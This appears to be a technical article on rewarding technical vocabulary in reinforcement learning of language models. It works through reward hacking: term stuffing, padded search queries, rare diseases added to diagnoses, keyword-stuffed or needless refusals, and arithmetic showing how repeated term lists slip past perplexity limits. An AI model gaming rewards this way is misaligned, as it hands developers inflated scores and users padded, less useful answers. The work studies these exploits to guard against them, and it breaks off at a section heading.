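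A judge can distinguish "stop heparin and start warfarin" from the reverse, accept a synonym that no list contains, and notice that an expert term is wrong for the patient. It can also enforce a rule such as "explain any jargon", which word matching cannot check. With a criterion such as "mentions whiplash", a judge does little more than match words, at a higher cost. A better criterion would require the answer to explain why whiplash is likely in this case. Judges may also score jargon highly even when it adds nothing, so developers should test a judge on plain and technical versions of the same answer before relying on it.

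Judging substance takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues trained on 5,166 prompts three times, with eight answers per prompt on each pass, so the judge had to process about 124,000 answers and give 1.4 million verdicts on individual criteria. It occupied four of their eight graphics processors throughout training.

A cheaper judge can be a false economy, as the results with GPT-4o-mini show, but the largest model isn't always necessary. On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4 percent of criteria, compared with 92.1 percent for the version six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9 percent, and in most of the remaining cases it gave credit when it shouldn't have. Spending an afternoon checking candidate judges' verdicts against those of experts could therefore save much of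 the cost.

They also found a way to tell when training has stopped helping that takes little compute. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end, but the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

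## Whether technical wording marks a better answer

One argument for rewarding terms from a list is that good answers tend to contain technical terms. A stronger claim is that adding terms makes an answer better. The first claim may be enough early in training, because at that stage GRPO favors whichever sampled answers happen to contain more terms. Once the policy has learned to add terms to earn the reward, only the stronger claim can justify the reward.

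The use of technical terms helps to identify expert writing, as Cai and colleagues found with court judgments. But a text that is recognizably written by a judge may not be the most useful answer for the person who asked, so the value of technical wording also depends on the reader.

### The same answer with and without jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, flattery, vagueness or jargon. They define jargon as specialized terminology used even where it isn't necessary. In their example, a plain answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

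The jargon test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer with advanced jargon, and then rewrote that version in simple language. The test compares only the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting should be present in both.

Three crowd workers judged each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues screened them for fluent English and reliable past work, but not for knowledge of the subject. The majority chose the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear winner (20.9 percent). Judging by the agreement rate, all three workers made the same choice in only about a third of those pairs, so the preference for plain wording was common but far from universal. The test may also slightly exaggerate this preference, because GPT-4o wrote the plain version specifically for non-experts, and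 an ordinary answer would be more technical than that version but less technical than the jargon one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred in 54.4 percent of cases. Yet adding jargon to an answer usually made people like it less. Both results can be true if knowledgeable answers tend to contain both useful facts and technical terms. Differences in the questions and raters between the two datasets may also explain some of the gap.

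The training data offer only weak evidence that a vocabulary reward would help even a little. The 54.4 percent figure is barely better than chance, and it describes answers whose writers had no reason to add technical terms to raise a score.

### Novices, experts and irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a similar question for longer. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more satisfying. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues describe those experiments and report two of their own in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024).

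Participants in the 2008 study read about psychological findings, such as the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it, and rated an explanation from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason, for instance that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while bad ones restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the argument.

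Weisberg and colleagues ran the test on 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not experts', and it lowered experts' ratings of good explanations.

Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, whose expertise ranged from no high school diploma to a university post in neuroscience. Adding neuroscience to the explanations raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. Even so, expertise did not make people measurably better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference on a seven-point scale, and some experts highly rated explanations that explained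 nothing.

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect on laypeople. The effect varies with the material and the audience. In a classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one.

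*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) compared neuroscience jargon with plain references to the brain and found no difference in people's responses. The appeal of neuroscience explanations seems to come from mentioning the brain, whether or not the wording is technical. A finding cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) is closer to term stuffing, since it shows that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the phenomenon.

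These results seem to conflict with the crowd workers' dislike of jargon, but the psychologists added a readable sentence to an explanation that people could already follow, whereas GPT-4o replaced ordinary words throughout the answer. Lay readers may well be impressed by one scientific-sounding remark and put off by a paragraph they can't understand. If so, a policy that adds an occasional technical term could raise its ratings from non-experts without improving its answers, and a developer would need expert raters to notice.

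### How reward models respond to jargon

During training, developers usually use reward models and judge models instead of asking people to rate every answer, and these models may respond to jargon differently than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data. On average, these models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people.

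The models chose jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, so they did not prefer it. The problem is that their choices were almost unrelated to those of people, who chose jargon in 20.9 percent of pairs. If the choices were completely unrelated, models and people would disagree in about 49 percent of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They actually disagreed in over 50 percent.

A reward model that scores answers the same with or without jargon would not by itself teach a policy to use more of it. But if a developer adds a vocabulary reward, such a model does little to offset it. A lay reader would mark down an answer about "adipocyte lipolysis", but the reward model often wouldn't, and the term list would raise the answer's score.

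Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by training the reward models on extra examples. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon, and had GPT-4o add jargon only to the answer that people had rejected. They fine-tuned each model on 750 of these pairs and 250 ordinary ones, so that jargon appeared mostly in the rejected answers.

The models chose jargon in about 22 percent of pairs, down 25.8 points and almost the same as the figure for people. Their disagreement with people fell by 17.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 31.1). General performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement for jargon was larger than for most of the other features. Average disagreement across all five fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and flattery.

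However, the models seem to have learned how often people prefer jargon, but not when they prefer it. At rates of about 22 and 21 percent, unrelated choices would disagree about 34 percent of the time, and the observed disagreement was still above 33 percent. This is understandable, because the extra examples never included a case where the technical version was better. The remedy could be harmful for a model that answers cardiologists, since it teaches the model to disfavor technical terms in general, from pairs that don't specify the reader.

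The three judge models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares reports by data-science agents, three newer judges agreed with human votes in 66 to 67 percent of pairs and gave more weight to statistical justification than people did. A judge may also reward technical terms because its rubric does, as when medical rubrics gave points for naming an item without analyzing it.

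### Legal padding at equal length

In most natural text, an answer with more jargon is also longer or more detailed. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one designed to fool a reward model. The benchmark combines 784 new pairs on law, policy and compliance with 419 from an existing general test.

For the professional pairs, two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one particular flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the results under the attorneys' supervision. These "fooling" answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so length can explain very little of a reward model's choice.

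One of the eight professional flaws, legalese padding, is close to term stuffing. The fooling answer keeps the legal conclusion but expresses it in heavier legal language, for example with Latin maxims that add no substance. The table compares it with four other flaws. The figures are the shares of test pairs in which a reward model failed to score the good answer higher, for eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters:

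| Flaw in the fooling answer | Average of eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier legal language, same conclusion | 22% | 13–39% |
| Invented court cases | 23% | 2–66% |
| Extra citations that don't support the point | 29% | 4–54% |
| One required part of a legal test left out | 38% | 21–54% |
| "Likely", "generally" and similar caveats removed | 40% | 23–79% |

Most of the models were therefore fairly robust to legal padding. They were worse at detecting when an answer left out part of a legal test, which changes the substance but almost none of the vocabulary. A lawyer would probably care more about that omission than about an unnecessary *res ipsa loquitur*. On average, a confident tone caused errors more often than technical wording did.

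Padding fooled two models most often, 39 and 33 percent of the time, and both were among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Their shared training data is a plausible cause, because jargon is slightly more common in its preferred answers. However, the comparison involves few models, and each percentage is based on only 69 pairs.

Liu and colleagues propose an edit that requires no further training. The reward models they studied represent each answer as a long list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight, and add up the products to get the score. The edit changes only these final weights. For each type of flaw, the method finds the training pairs in which the model preferred the fooling answer and averages the differences between the two lists of numbers. This gives a direction, meaning a pattern of differences that fooling answers share. The method then removes the part of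 the weights that rewards movement in that direction:

new weights = old weights − α × (part of the old weights along the fooling directions)

Suppose each answer is scored on two numbers, with weights of 3 and 4, and that on average fooling answers differ from good ones only in the first number. One fooling answer is 2 higher than a good answer on the first number and 1 lower on the second, so it wins by 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 points. With α at 1, the first weight becomes 0 and the fooling answer loses by 4 points. With α at 1.25, the first weight becomes −0.75 and it loses by 5.5 points.

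Liu and colleagues chose an α between 1.10 and 2.50 for each of the eight models. Because these values are all above 1, the edited models deduct points for features they used to reward. An honest answer with those features also loses points, just as an answer might lose points for a justified technical term after the retraining that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried.

For each model, Liu and colleagues' edit targeted the three or four professional flaws that most often led it to prefer the worse answer. On pairs with those flaws, the models preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average after the edit, and 13.7 points more often than after the better of two fine-tuning methods. On untargeted flaws, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

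The average is weak evidence about padding, which was a target for only two of the eight models. The method estimated the padding direction from four examples that fooled one model and three that fooled the other. These two models' preference for the good answer rose from 72.2 to 80.3 percent and from 83.8 to 92.4 percent, but these figures combine padding with invented cases and unsupportive citations.

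Polished prose alone doesn't seem to explain the bias either. Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction from the difference between long and short good answers, which captures elaboration and complex vocabulary as well as length. Removing only this direction lowered performance on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full fooling directions raised it by 16.7. They did not train a policy with any of the edited models, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn another way to earn the same reward.

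### A reward for using fewer terms

If technical wording puts off lay readers, a developer can reverse the reward and pay a model to avoid it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, also listed as *RephQA*, did this for patients' questions on subjects such as smoking, diabetes and cholesterol. Their list of 2,058 medical terms works as a blacklist:

reward = −(|reading grade − 6| + share of listed terms + 50 if the answer is useless)

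The reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

An answer with 12 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of 6.8. If 3 percent of its words are on the list of technical words, and the formula counts that share in percentage points, its reward is −(0.8 + 3), or −3.8. The list catches short technical words such as "stent", which the grade alone would miss. Answers that a language model judges useless get a large penalty, because "I do not have enough information" is easy to read and free of jargon, and would otherwise score well.

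Because standard GRPO treats all of an answer's tokens alike, Qiu and colleagues also tried a token-level version, which gives each token of a listed term three times the weight of other tokens when it distributes the term part of the reward:

token reward = answer's reward × token's weight / average weight in the answer

Suppose a 20-token answer contains one listed term of a single token, so the term part of its reward is −5. If the term has a weight of 3 and every other token has a weight of 1, the average weight is (19 × 1 + 3)/20, or 1.1. The term gets −5 × 3/1.1, or about −13.6, and every other token gets about −4.5. If the group's rewards have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, the term's advantage is −4.3 and the other tokens' is 0.2. Standard GRPO would have given every token an advantage of 0. The update makes the term much less likely and barely changes the probabilities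 of the other tokens, whether or not the answer needs the term.

The token-level version had the desired effect on wording. On average across three models, it lowered the reading grade by 41.4 percent and the share of listed terms by 73.3 percent. Qiu and colleagues then checked whether the answers still contained the necessary information. They gave each answer to a second language model, which had to use it to solve a multiple-choice question based on an expert-reviewed reference. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that ask for advice:

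| Version | Reading grade | Listed terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 3.31% | 85.53% |
| Prompted for simple language | 3.57 | 2.32% | 69.81% |
| Standard GRPO | 5.66 | 1.99% | 76.73% |
| Token-level GRPO | 5.29 | 0.90% | 75.47% |

Training the model to avoid terms lowered its accuracy by about ten points. But the prompted version kept more of the listed terms and lost more accuracy, so missing terms can't fully explain the drop. The prompt also asked for very short answers, and leaving out sentences probably lowers accuracy more than replacing words. The token-level version used less than half as many terms as standard GRPO but answered only two fewer of the 159 questions correctly, a drop of 1.3 points.

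The loss of accuracy also depends on the question. When patients asked for a definition, the same model's accuracy fell only from 92.54 to 91.04 percent with token-level training. Plain words can often convey a definition, but advice may consist of several options whose names are part of the information. In one example, the trained model answered a question about cholesterol drugs by naming statins and covering the other classes, including fibrates and niacin, in one vague sentence without naming them. A patient who takes a fibrate would not have found it in the answer.

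Rewarding either a high or a low density of technical terms can make an answer worse. For many patients, the best answer names the drug, so that they can read a prescription, and then explains it in ordinary language. A reward for high density, like ExpressMind's, penalizes the explanation, and a reward for low density penalizes the name.

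## How vocabulary rewards are gamed

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes four answers about a truck leaking chemicals on an expressway, and each listed term counts as one word. The three columns on the right show the advantages under three different rewards:

| Answer | Listed terms / words | Density | Density alone | Count alone | Density and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2 / 40 | 0.05 | −1.04 | −1.37 | 0.42 |
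| Professional and correct | 8 / 40 | 0.20 | −0.62 | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| Correct but stuffed | 18 / 40 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| Bare list of terms | 12 / 12 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.34 | −1.72 |

When density is the only reward, the mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.361. Training then makes the plain and professional answers less likely and the bare list much more likely, even though the list contains no instructions for the crews.

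The list's short length strengthens this effect. As Verma explains, GRPO's usual averaging over tokens dilutes the penalty on a long wrong answer. The same averaging spreads a short answer's advantage over fewer tokens, so each token gets a larger share. If every word is one token, each of the list's 12 tokens gets 1.59/12, or about 0.13, while each of the professional answer's 40 tokens gets −0.62/40, or about −0.016.

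If the developer rewards the number of terms without dividing by length, the answer stuffed with terms gets the highest reward. Rewarding term coverage gives the same advantages as rewarding the count if no answer repeats a term and every term used is one the developer expects.

The last column adds a reward for correctness, with weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.2 for density. The bare list earns 0.20 and the other answers earn between 0.71 and 0.79, so training quickly discourages lists. But the stuffed answer has the highest advantage, ahead of the professional one. A developer who checks only for bare lists would think the problem was solved and miss that training still favors stuffing.

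Removing the list also makes the stuffed answer stand out more. If the policy writes a second plain answer in place of the list, and all four answers are correct, the two plain answers get −0.84 each, the professional answer 0.08 and the stuffed one 1.61. The professional answer gains only when it is denser than the rest of its group, so the reward keeps pushing the policy past a professional level of density.

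### Why a small weight does not keep the influence small

A developer might accept some bias toward dense answers and try to limit it with a low weight on vocabulary. Under GRPO this fails whenever the answers tie on everything else. Let c be the score that all the answers share, w the weight on vocabulary, and d an answer's term density:

reward = c + w × d

advantage = (w × d − w × mean density) / (w × standard deviation of density) = (d − mean density) / standard deviation of density

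When a group of answers is equally correct, GRPO cancels both their shared correctness score, by subtracting the mean reward, and the vocabulary reward's weight, by dividing by the standard deviation. If four such answers earn 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.04, the last has an advantage of 1.73. Cutting the weight tenfold lowers its reward to 1.004 and the standard deviation from 0.0173 to 0.00173, so the advantage stays at 1.73.

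Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same result for any small secondary reward. They also include the tiny constant that programmers add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which the formula above leaves out. Their constant is 0.000001, and it limits the influence of a small weight only when the weight is extremely small. If the extra 0.04 came from a weight of 0.2 and a density 0.2 higher than the others', the developer would have to lower the weight to about 0.00001 to halve the advantage.

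The advantage of 1.73 is also the largest possible in a group of four answers. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the limit for a group of G answers as the square root of G − 1. ExpressMind's developers sampled 16 plans per prompt, so a plan slightly denser than 15 otherwise identical ones would get an advantage of 3.87.

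The weight does matter when some answers are right and others wrong. With rewards of 1.04, 1.00, 0 and 0, the two correct answers have advantages of about 1.04 and 0.96, so the extra terms make a difference of only 0.08. Cutting the weight tenfold reduces this to 0.008. Vocabulary therefore has most influence on prompts that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so more of what it learns comes from the vocabulary reward.

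In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of a bonus's weight, although the bonus rewarded prediction instead of vocabulary. An agent did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. It earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. At each weight Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agent learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. Its predictions became almost perfect, but it ended up completing at most 1 percent of its tasks.

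The advantages were about the same size at all three weights. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to its level in training without the bonus. The larger models improved for a while before they collapsed, so an early check would have looked encouraging. ALFWorld is a harsher setting than most vocabulary training because agents often fail every attempt at a task, and then the attempts differ only in small rewards.

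Wang concludes that a vocabulary reward is dangerous as long as it still varies within groups of answers that differ little in other ways. Term density can keep varying indefinitely, but coverage stops affecting training once every answer contains all the expected terms.

A small reward that breaks ties can also be useful. Gwak and Ritter raised or lowered the reward for answers that matched the group's most common answer by at most 0.05, depending on patterns in the model's certainty about each token. After training on 30 competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests was about two points higher than after the same training without the adjustment. So amplification does harm only if the tie-breaker favors worse answers, as term density does when it ranks an answer stuffed with terms above a professional one.

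GRPO is not always easier to game than other algorithms. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other replies. If one of eight replies contains the sentence and the rest earn −1, GRPO gives that reply an advantage of 2.65. RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other replies and doesn't divide by the spread, gives it 6.

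After training, a judge model classed 48 to 53 percent of replies from the GRPO models as reward hacking, compared with 67 to 68 percent for RLOO. A third algorithm, DAPO, had about the same rate as RLOO with the smallest model but the lowest rate of all, 45.5 percent, with the eight-billion-parameter model. Dividing rewards by their spread thus reduces the effect of a huge bonus and magnifies the effect of a tiny one, such as the usual vocabulary reward.

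### Long lists of emotion words

Researchers have reported several exploits that resemble term stuffing, though the rewards were not based on lists of professional terms. The model in *AffectGPT-RL* names the emotions a person shows in a short video, using any words. Its main reward compares these words with human labels and treats synonyms as one emotion. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words because extra synonyms didn't change the score and any other extra word might match a label.

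The researchers multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the model names more emotions than the human annotators did. They tried three versions. In the table, n is the number of human labels and m the number of emotion words the model writes:

| Factor when m is larger than n | 3 labels, 4 words | 3 labels, 12 words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (m − n + 1) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 67.60 |
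| n / m | 0.75 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| ln n / ln m | 0.79 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three versions stopped the overlong answers, but the strictest also made the reward deteriorate, so the researchers recommend one of the other two. The logarithmic version is meant to be the mildest. But if the annotators gave only one label, ln n is 0, and a model that names two emotions gets no reward even if one of them is right. The n/m version gives such an answer half credit, so it is the safer choice.

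The model trained without a penalty had the highest test score, even though its answers were the least readable. The test used the same metric as the reward, so it couldn't detect the extra synonyms either. A developer who rewards term coverage and then reports term coverage as the result would have the same problem.

Limiting length this way is harder with professional terms. Each video comes with a number of correct labels, which determines how many words are too many. An accident plan or a legal opinion has no such number unless the developer lists the expected terms for each prompt.

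### Search queries padded with extra meanings

A policy can learn to add keywords even if nobody gives it a list of them. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a short-video platform that takes a user's search query and the last video the user watched, and writes a more specific query. The platform's relevance model then scores the new query against videos that users tended to click and videos they tended to ignore. The reward is roughly the first score divided by the second, so the policy has to make the query fit the clicked videos better than the ignored ones.

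During a pilot, the policy began adding clauses that listed several things the user might have meant. Someone who searches for "frosting" after watching a cake video might want a recipe, a color or a piping nozzle, and a query that names all three shares words with more videos. Wen and colleagues found that the relevance model gave slightly higher scores when more words overlapped. The clicked videos also covered a wider range of meanings than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised the numerator and left the denominator almost unchanged.

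A second loophole made the problem worse. The system cut off every query at 30 tokens before scoring it, so the policy lost no reward by writing past the limit. The reward kept improving, and Wen and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also tracked the average query length and the share of queries that reached the limit, both of which were rising.

They multiplied the reward by two further factors:

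reward = original reward × min(25 / length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the limit cuts the query off

A query cut off at 30 tokens keeps 0.991 × 0.98, or about 97.1 percent, of its original reward. The deduction is less than 3 percent, but padding also added little. If the extra words raise the score on clicked videos by 1 percent and change nothing else, the original reward rises by about 1.2 percent.

Wen and colleagues then trained two versions on the same week of data and tested both on the following week:

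| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of queries cut off | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The shorter queries were more relevant, so padding was not the best way to raise the relevance score. The policy had probably learned to pad because padding was easy to find, and a small penalty was enough to change that. The training method may also have helped. Instead of using GRPO, Wen and colleagues sampled 30 queries, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained the policy to prefer the better query in each pair. The program drops pairs whose scores are too close, but the size of the gap has no other effect, so a small penalty can matter a great deal if it changes which queries rank highest.

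The relevance model favored matching words slightly, as a side effect of how it judged whole videos. A reward based on a list of professional terms favors matching words by design, so a policy should find the same exploit more easily and is likely to gain more from each extra word.

### Rare diseases added to every case

Technical terms play a more direct part in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and requests tests to tell them apart. A larger language model checks whether the confirmed diagnosis is on the list.

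The reward depends on the position i of the correct diagnosis:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j in the list

The developers set τ to 0.8 for cases without test results. With this setting, a correct diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns 0.73. Adding a fourth disease lowers this to 0.72, and if only the fourth disease is correct, the list earns 0.017. The formula therefore rewards short lists that put the most likely disease first, as a good pathologist would. Yet Hua and colleagues report that models added rare diseases to every case to earn points, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex.

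They attribute the habit to unusual cases in the training data, and GRPO's arithmetic suggests how a few such cases could have so much influence. Suppose four lists for an unusual case score the same on everything else, but three miss the diagnosis and one, a padded list, includes it in fourth place. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.017, and the padded list's advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had received the full reward. On an ordinary case, an extra disease lowers the reward by only 0.012, but if the lists are otherwise equal, that small loss also becomes an advantage of −1.73. Whether the model learns to pad its lists therefore depends on how often each kind of case produces lists with different rewards, and hardly at all on the size of the reward for a fourth-place diagnosis.

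Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that the checking model finds to contradict the facts of the case or basic medical knowledge. The penalty is about 18 times what a correct disease in fourth place can earn, so it should stop the impossible diagnoses. But it doesn't apply to a rare disease that the patient could conceivably have, and the only deterrent to adding one is still the small loss of reward from a longer list.

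The models also learned to name disease categories so broad that the checking model accepted them as a match for many different diagnoses. To catch this, the developers compared each diagnosis with the diseases that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case report. A diagnosis that also matched most of these was too vague to count. However, only 384 of the 959 training cases listed rejected diseases.

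ExpressMind's density score rises with each new term from the term list, and the list contains no claims that a judge could reject as wrong. This makes the incentive to add terms stronger than in the pathology model, where a judge with the patient's file can often reject a wrong diagnosis and an extra disease usually lowers the score.

### Keyword coverage in image questions

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues tested rewards that match keywords directly. Their models had between 2 and 32 billion parameters and answered questions about images, some harmless and some risky enough that the model should refuse. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model answered or refused as it should. A second reward added points for the words of a reference answer:

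keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply)

A third reward added up to 0.75 points for naming things visible in the image, taken from a prepared list of about 19 entries per image. This evidence score again used a square root, so a passing mention of just one of 19 things gets 23 percent of the maximum. The reward also deducted up to 1.6 points, in proportion to the share of the reply's content words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer. This deduction was meant to discourage invented details, but it also penalizes accurate explanations that use different words.

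The evidence score and the deduction for unlisted words both reward adding listed words. Suppose a reply has 20 content words, 10 of them on neither list, and names one of 19 visible things. If the policy appends five more one-word entries, the evidence score rises by 0.25. The deduction falls from 0.80 to 0.64 because the 10 unlisted words are now a smaller share of the reply. The general length penalty of 0.01 per word subtracts only 0.05, so the total reward rises by 0.36 even though the five words add nothing to the answer.

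After training, the judge model classed these percentages of the replies as reward hacking:

| Parameters | Answer or refuse | With reference keywords | With reference and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that rewarding image keywords encouraged keyword stuffing, and they advise developers not to reward visual evidence if they can check it only by matching words. The hacking rate rose at every model size, but by only about 7 to 11 replies out of 320. The judge's instructions defined hacking mostly as needless refusals and generic or templated replies, so the rate doesn't directly count stuffed keywords. A refusal can also contain stuffed keywords, though. The researchers' instructions for a different judge include "I cannot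 assist. The image contains knives." as an example of an ungrounded reply.

As a fix, the same paper used a reward in which a judge model checks whether the reply's claims fit the image. Hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent with that reward, but the test used questions about charts, so the difference between the tasks may explain part of the contrast with the earlier result.

The fall from the first column of results to the second is much larger than the later rise. Keywords from a reference answer may well have helped, because the main exploit was to refuse harmless questions and a refusal contains few of those keywords. Yao and colleagues also reduced the reward for refusing in the same step, so the keywords can't account for the whole effect. Still, matching words probably made this reward harder to game. The keywords came from a good answer to the same question, unlike a shared list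 of professional terms.

### Isolating the effect of a term list

ExpressMind, DobicVLM, MamaReason and *Better Call Reward* all combine rewards for listed professional terms with other rewards, so it is hard to say how much stuffing a term list would cause by itself. A developer could test this by training with and without the list and asking experts to mark the terms that add nothing.

Even that comparison would not show whether the terms themselves caused an improvement, because a vocabulary reward also makes the policy learn from groups that would otherwise have been tied. As a control, Gwak and Ritter suggest calculating the secondary rewards as usual and then shuffling them at random among the tied answers. Each group keeps the same set of advantages, but the advantages no longer depend on the answers' content. If a policy trained on shuffled term scores improved as much as one trained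 on the real scores, the terms would not be the reason for the improvement.

Wang's results show why such a control is useful. In another experiment, Wang stopped rewarding predictions and instead trained the agent to imitate correct ones, which raised its success rate. Wang then replaced the correct predictions with shuffled or random text. In the first pair of comparisons, the agents trained on meaningless text completed an average of 78.8 percent of their tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for the agent trained on correct predictions.

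## Which safeguards stop term stuffing

The four answers about the leaking truck can be used to test any safeguard. When density is the only reward, the plain answer scores 0.05, the professional one 0.20, the stuffed one 0.45 and the bare list 1.00. A good safeguard should make training favor the professional answer over both the list and the stuffed answer, but most common safeguards only guard against the list.

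### Perplexity limits

Suppose a perplexity limit cuts the list's reward to 0 and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.175, and the advantages are −0.71 for the plain answer, 0.14 for the professional one, 1.57 for the stuffed one and −1.00 for the list. Training now discourages the list, but it reinforces fluent stuffing more strongly, because the stuffed answer's advantage was only 0.07 without the limit.

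ExpressMind relies on this safeguard, but Wang and colleagues calculate perplexity over the whole plan, so a list of terms can go unpenalized if the rest of the plan is fluent. Suppose a plan has 188 tokens of fluent text with a perplexity of 5, followed by 12 tokens of bare terms with a perplexity of 200. Perplexity averages logarithms over all the tokens, so the plan's perplexity is e^((188 × ln 5 + 12 × ln 200)/200), or about 6.2. With a limit of 20, the plan loses no reward. Calculating perplexity separately for each sentence would catch this list.

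Repeating a phrase is another way to get past the limit, because a phrase becomes easier to predict once it has appeared. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, predicted passages of 10 to 570 words almost perfectly after seeing them a few times.

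Suppose the bare list has a perplexity of 200 the first time and 1.1 in every later copy. Two copies in a row have a perplexity of 14.8 and four have 4.0, so both fall below a limit of 20. If the program counts every match, the density stays at 1.00. If it counts only distinct terms, four copies still have a density of 12/48, or 0.25, which is higher than the professional answer's. Repetition lowers perplexity less for strings of random tokens, so a list of unrelated terms may need more copies than an ordinary sentence would.

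Perplexity can also penalize good writing. Among several short texts by language models compared in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed text that used "carrot" in an unusual context had the highest. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) likewise found that perplexity does not penalize meaningless repetition. A sound plan could exceed the limit just because it deals with an unusual accident.

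Developers can catch repetition directly. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), on a model that checks images and text for manipulation, uses this penalty:

penalty = −(1 − distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)

Four copies of the 12-word list contain 46 three-word sequences, of which only 12 are distinct, so the repetition penalty is −0.74. A single copy gets no penalty, but the perplexity limit should catch it. A stuffed answer passes both checks if it reads smoothly and doesn't repeat itself.

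### Limiting drift or avoiding sharp peaks

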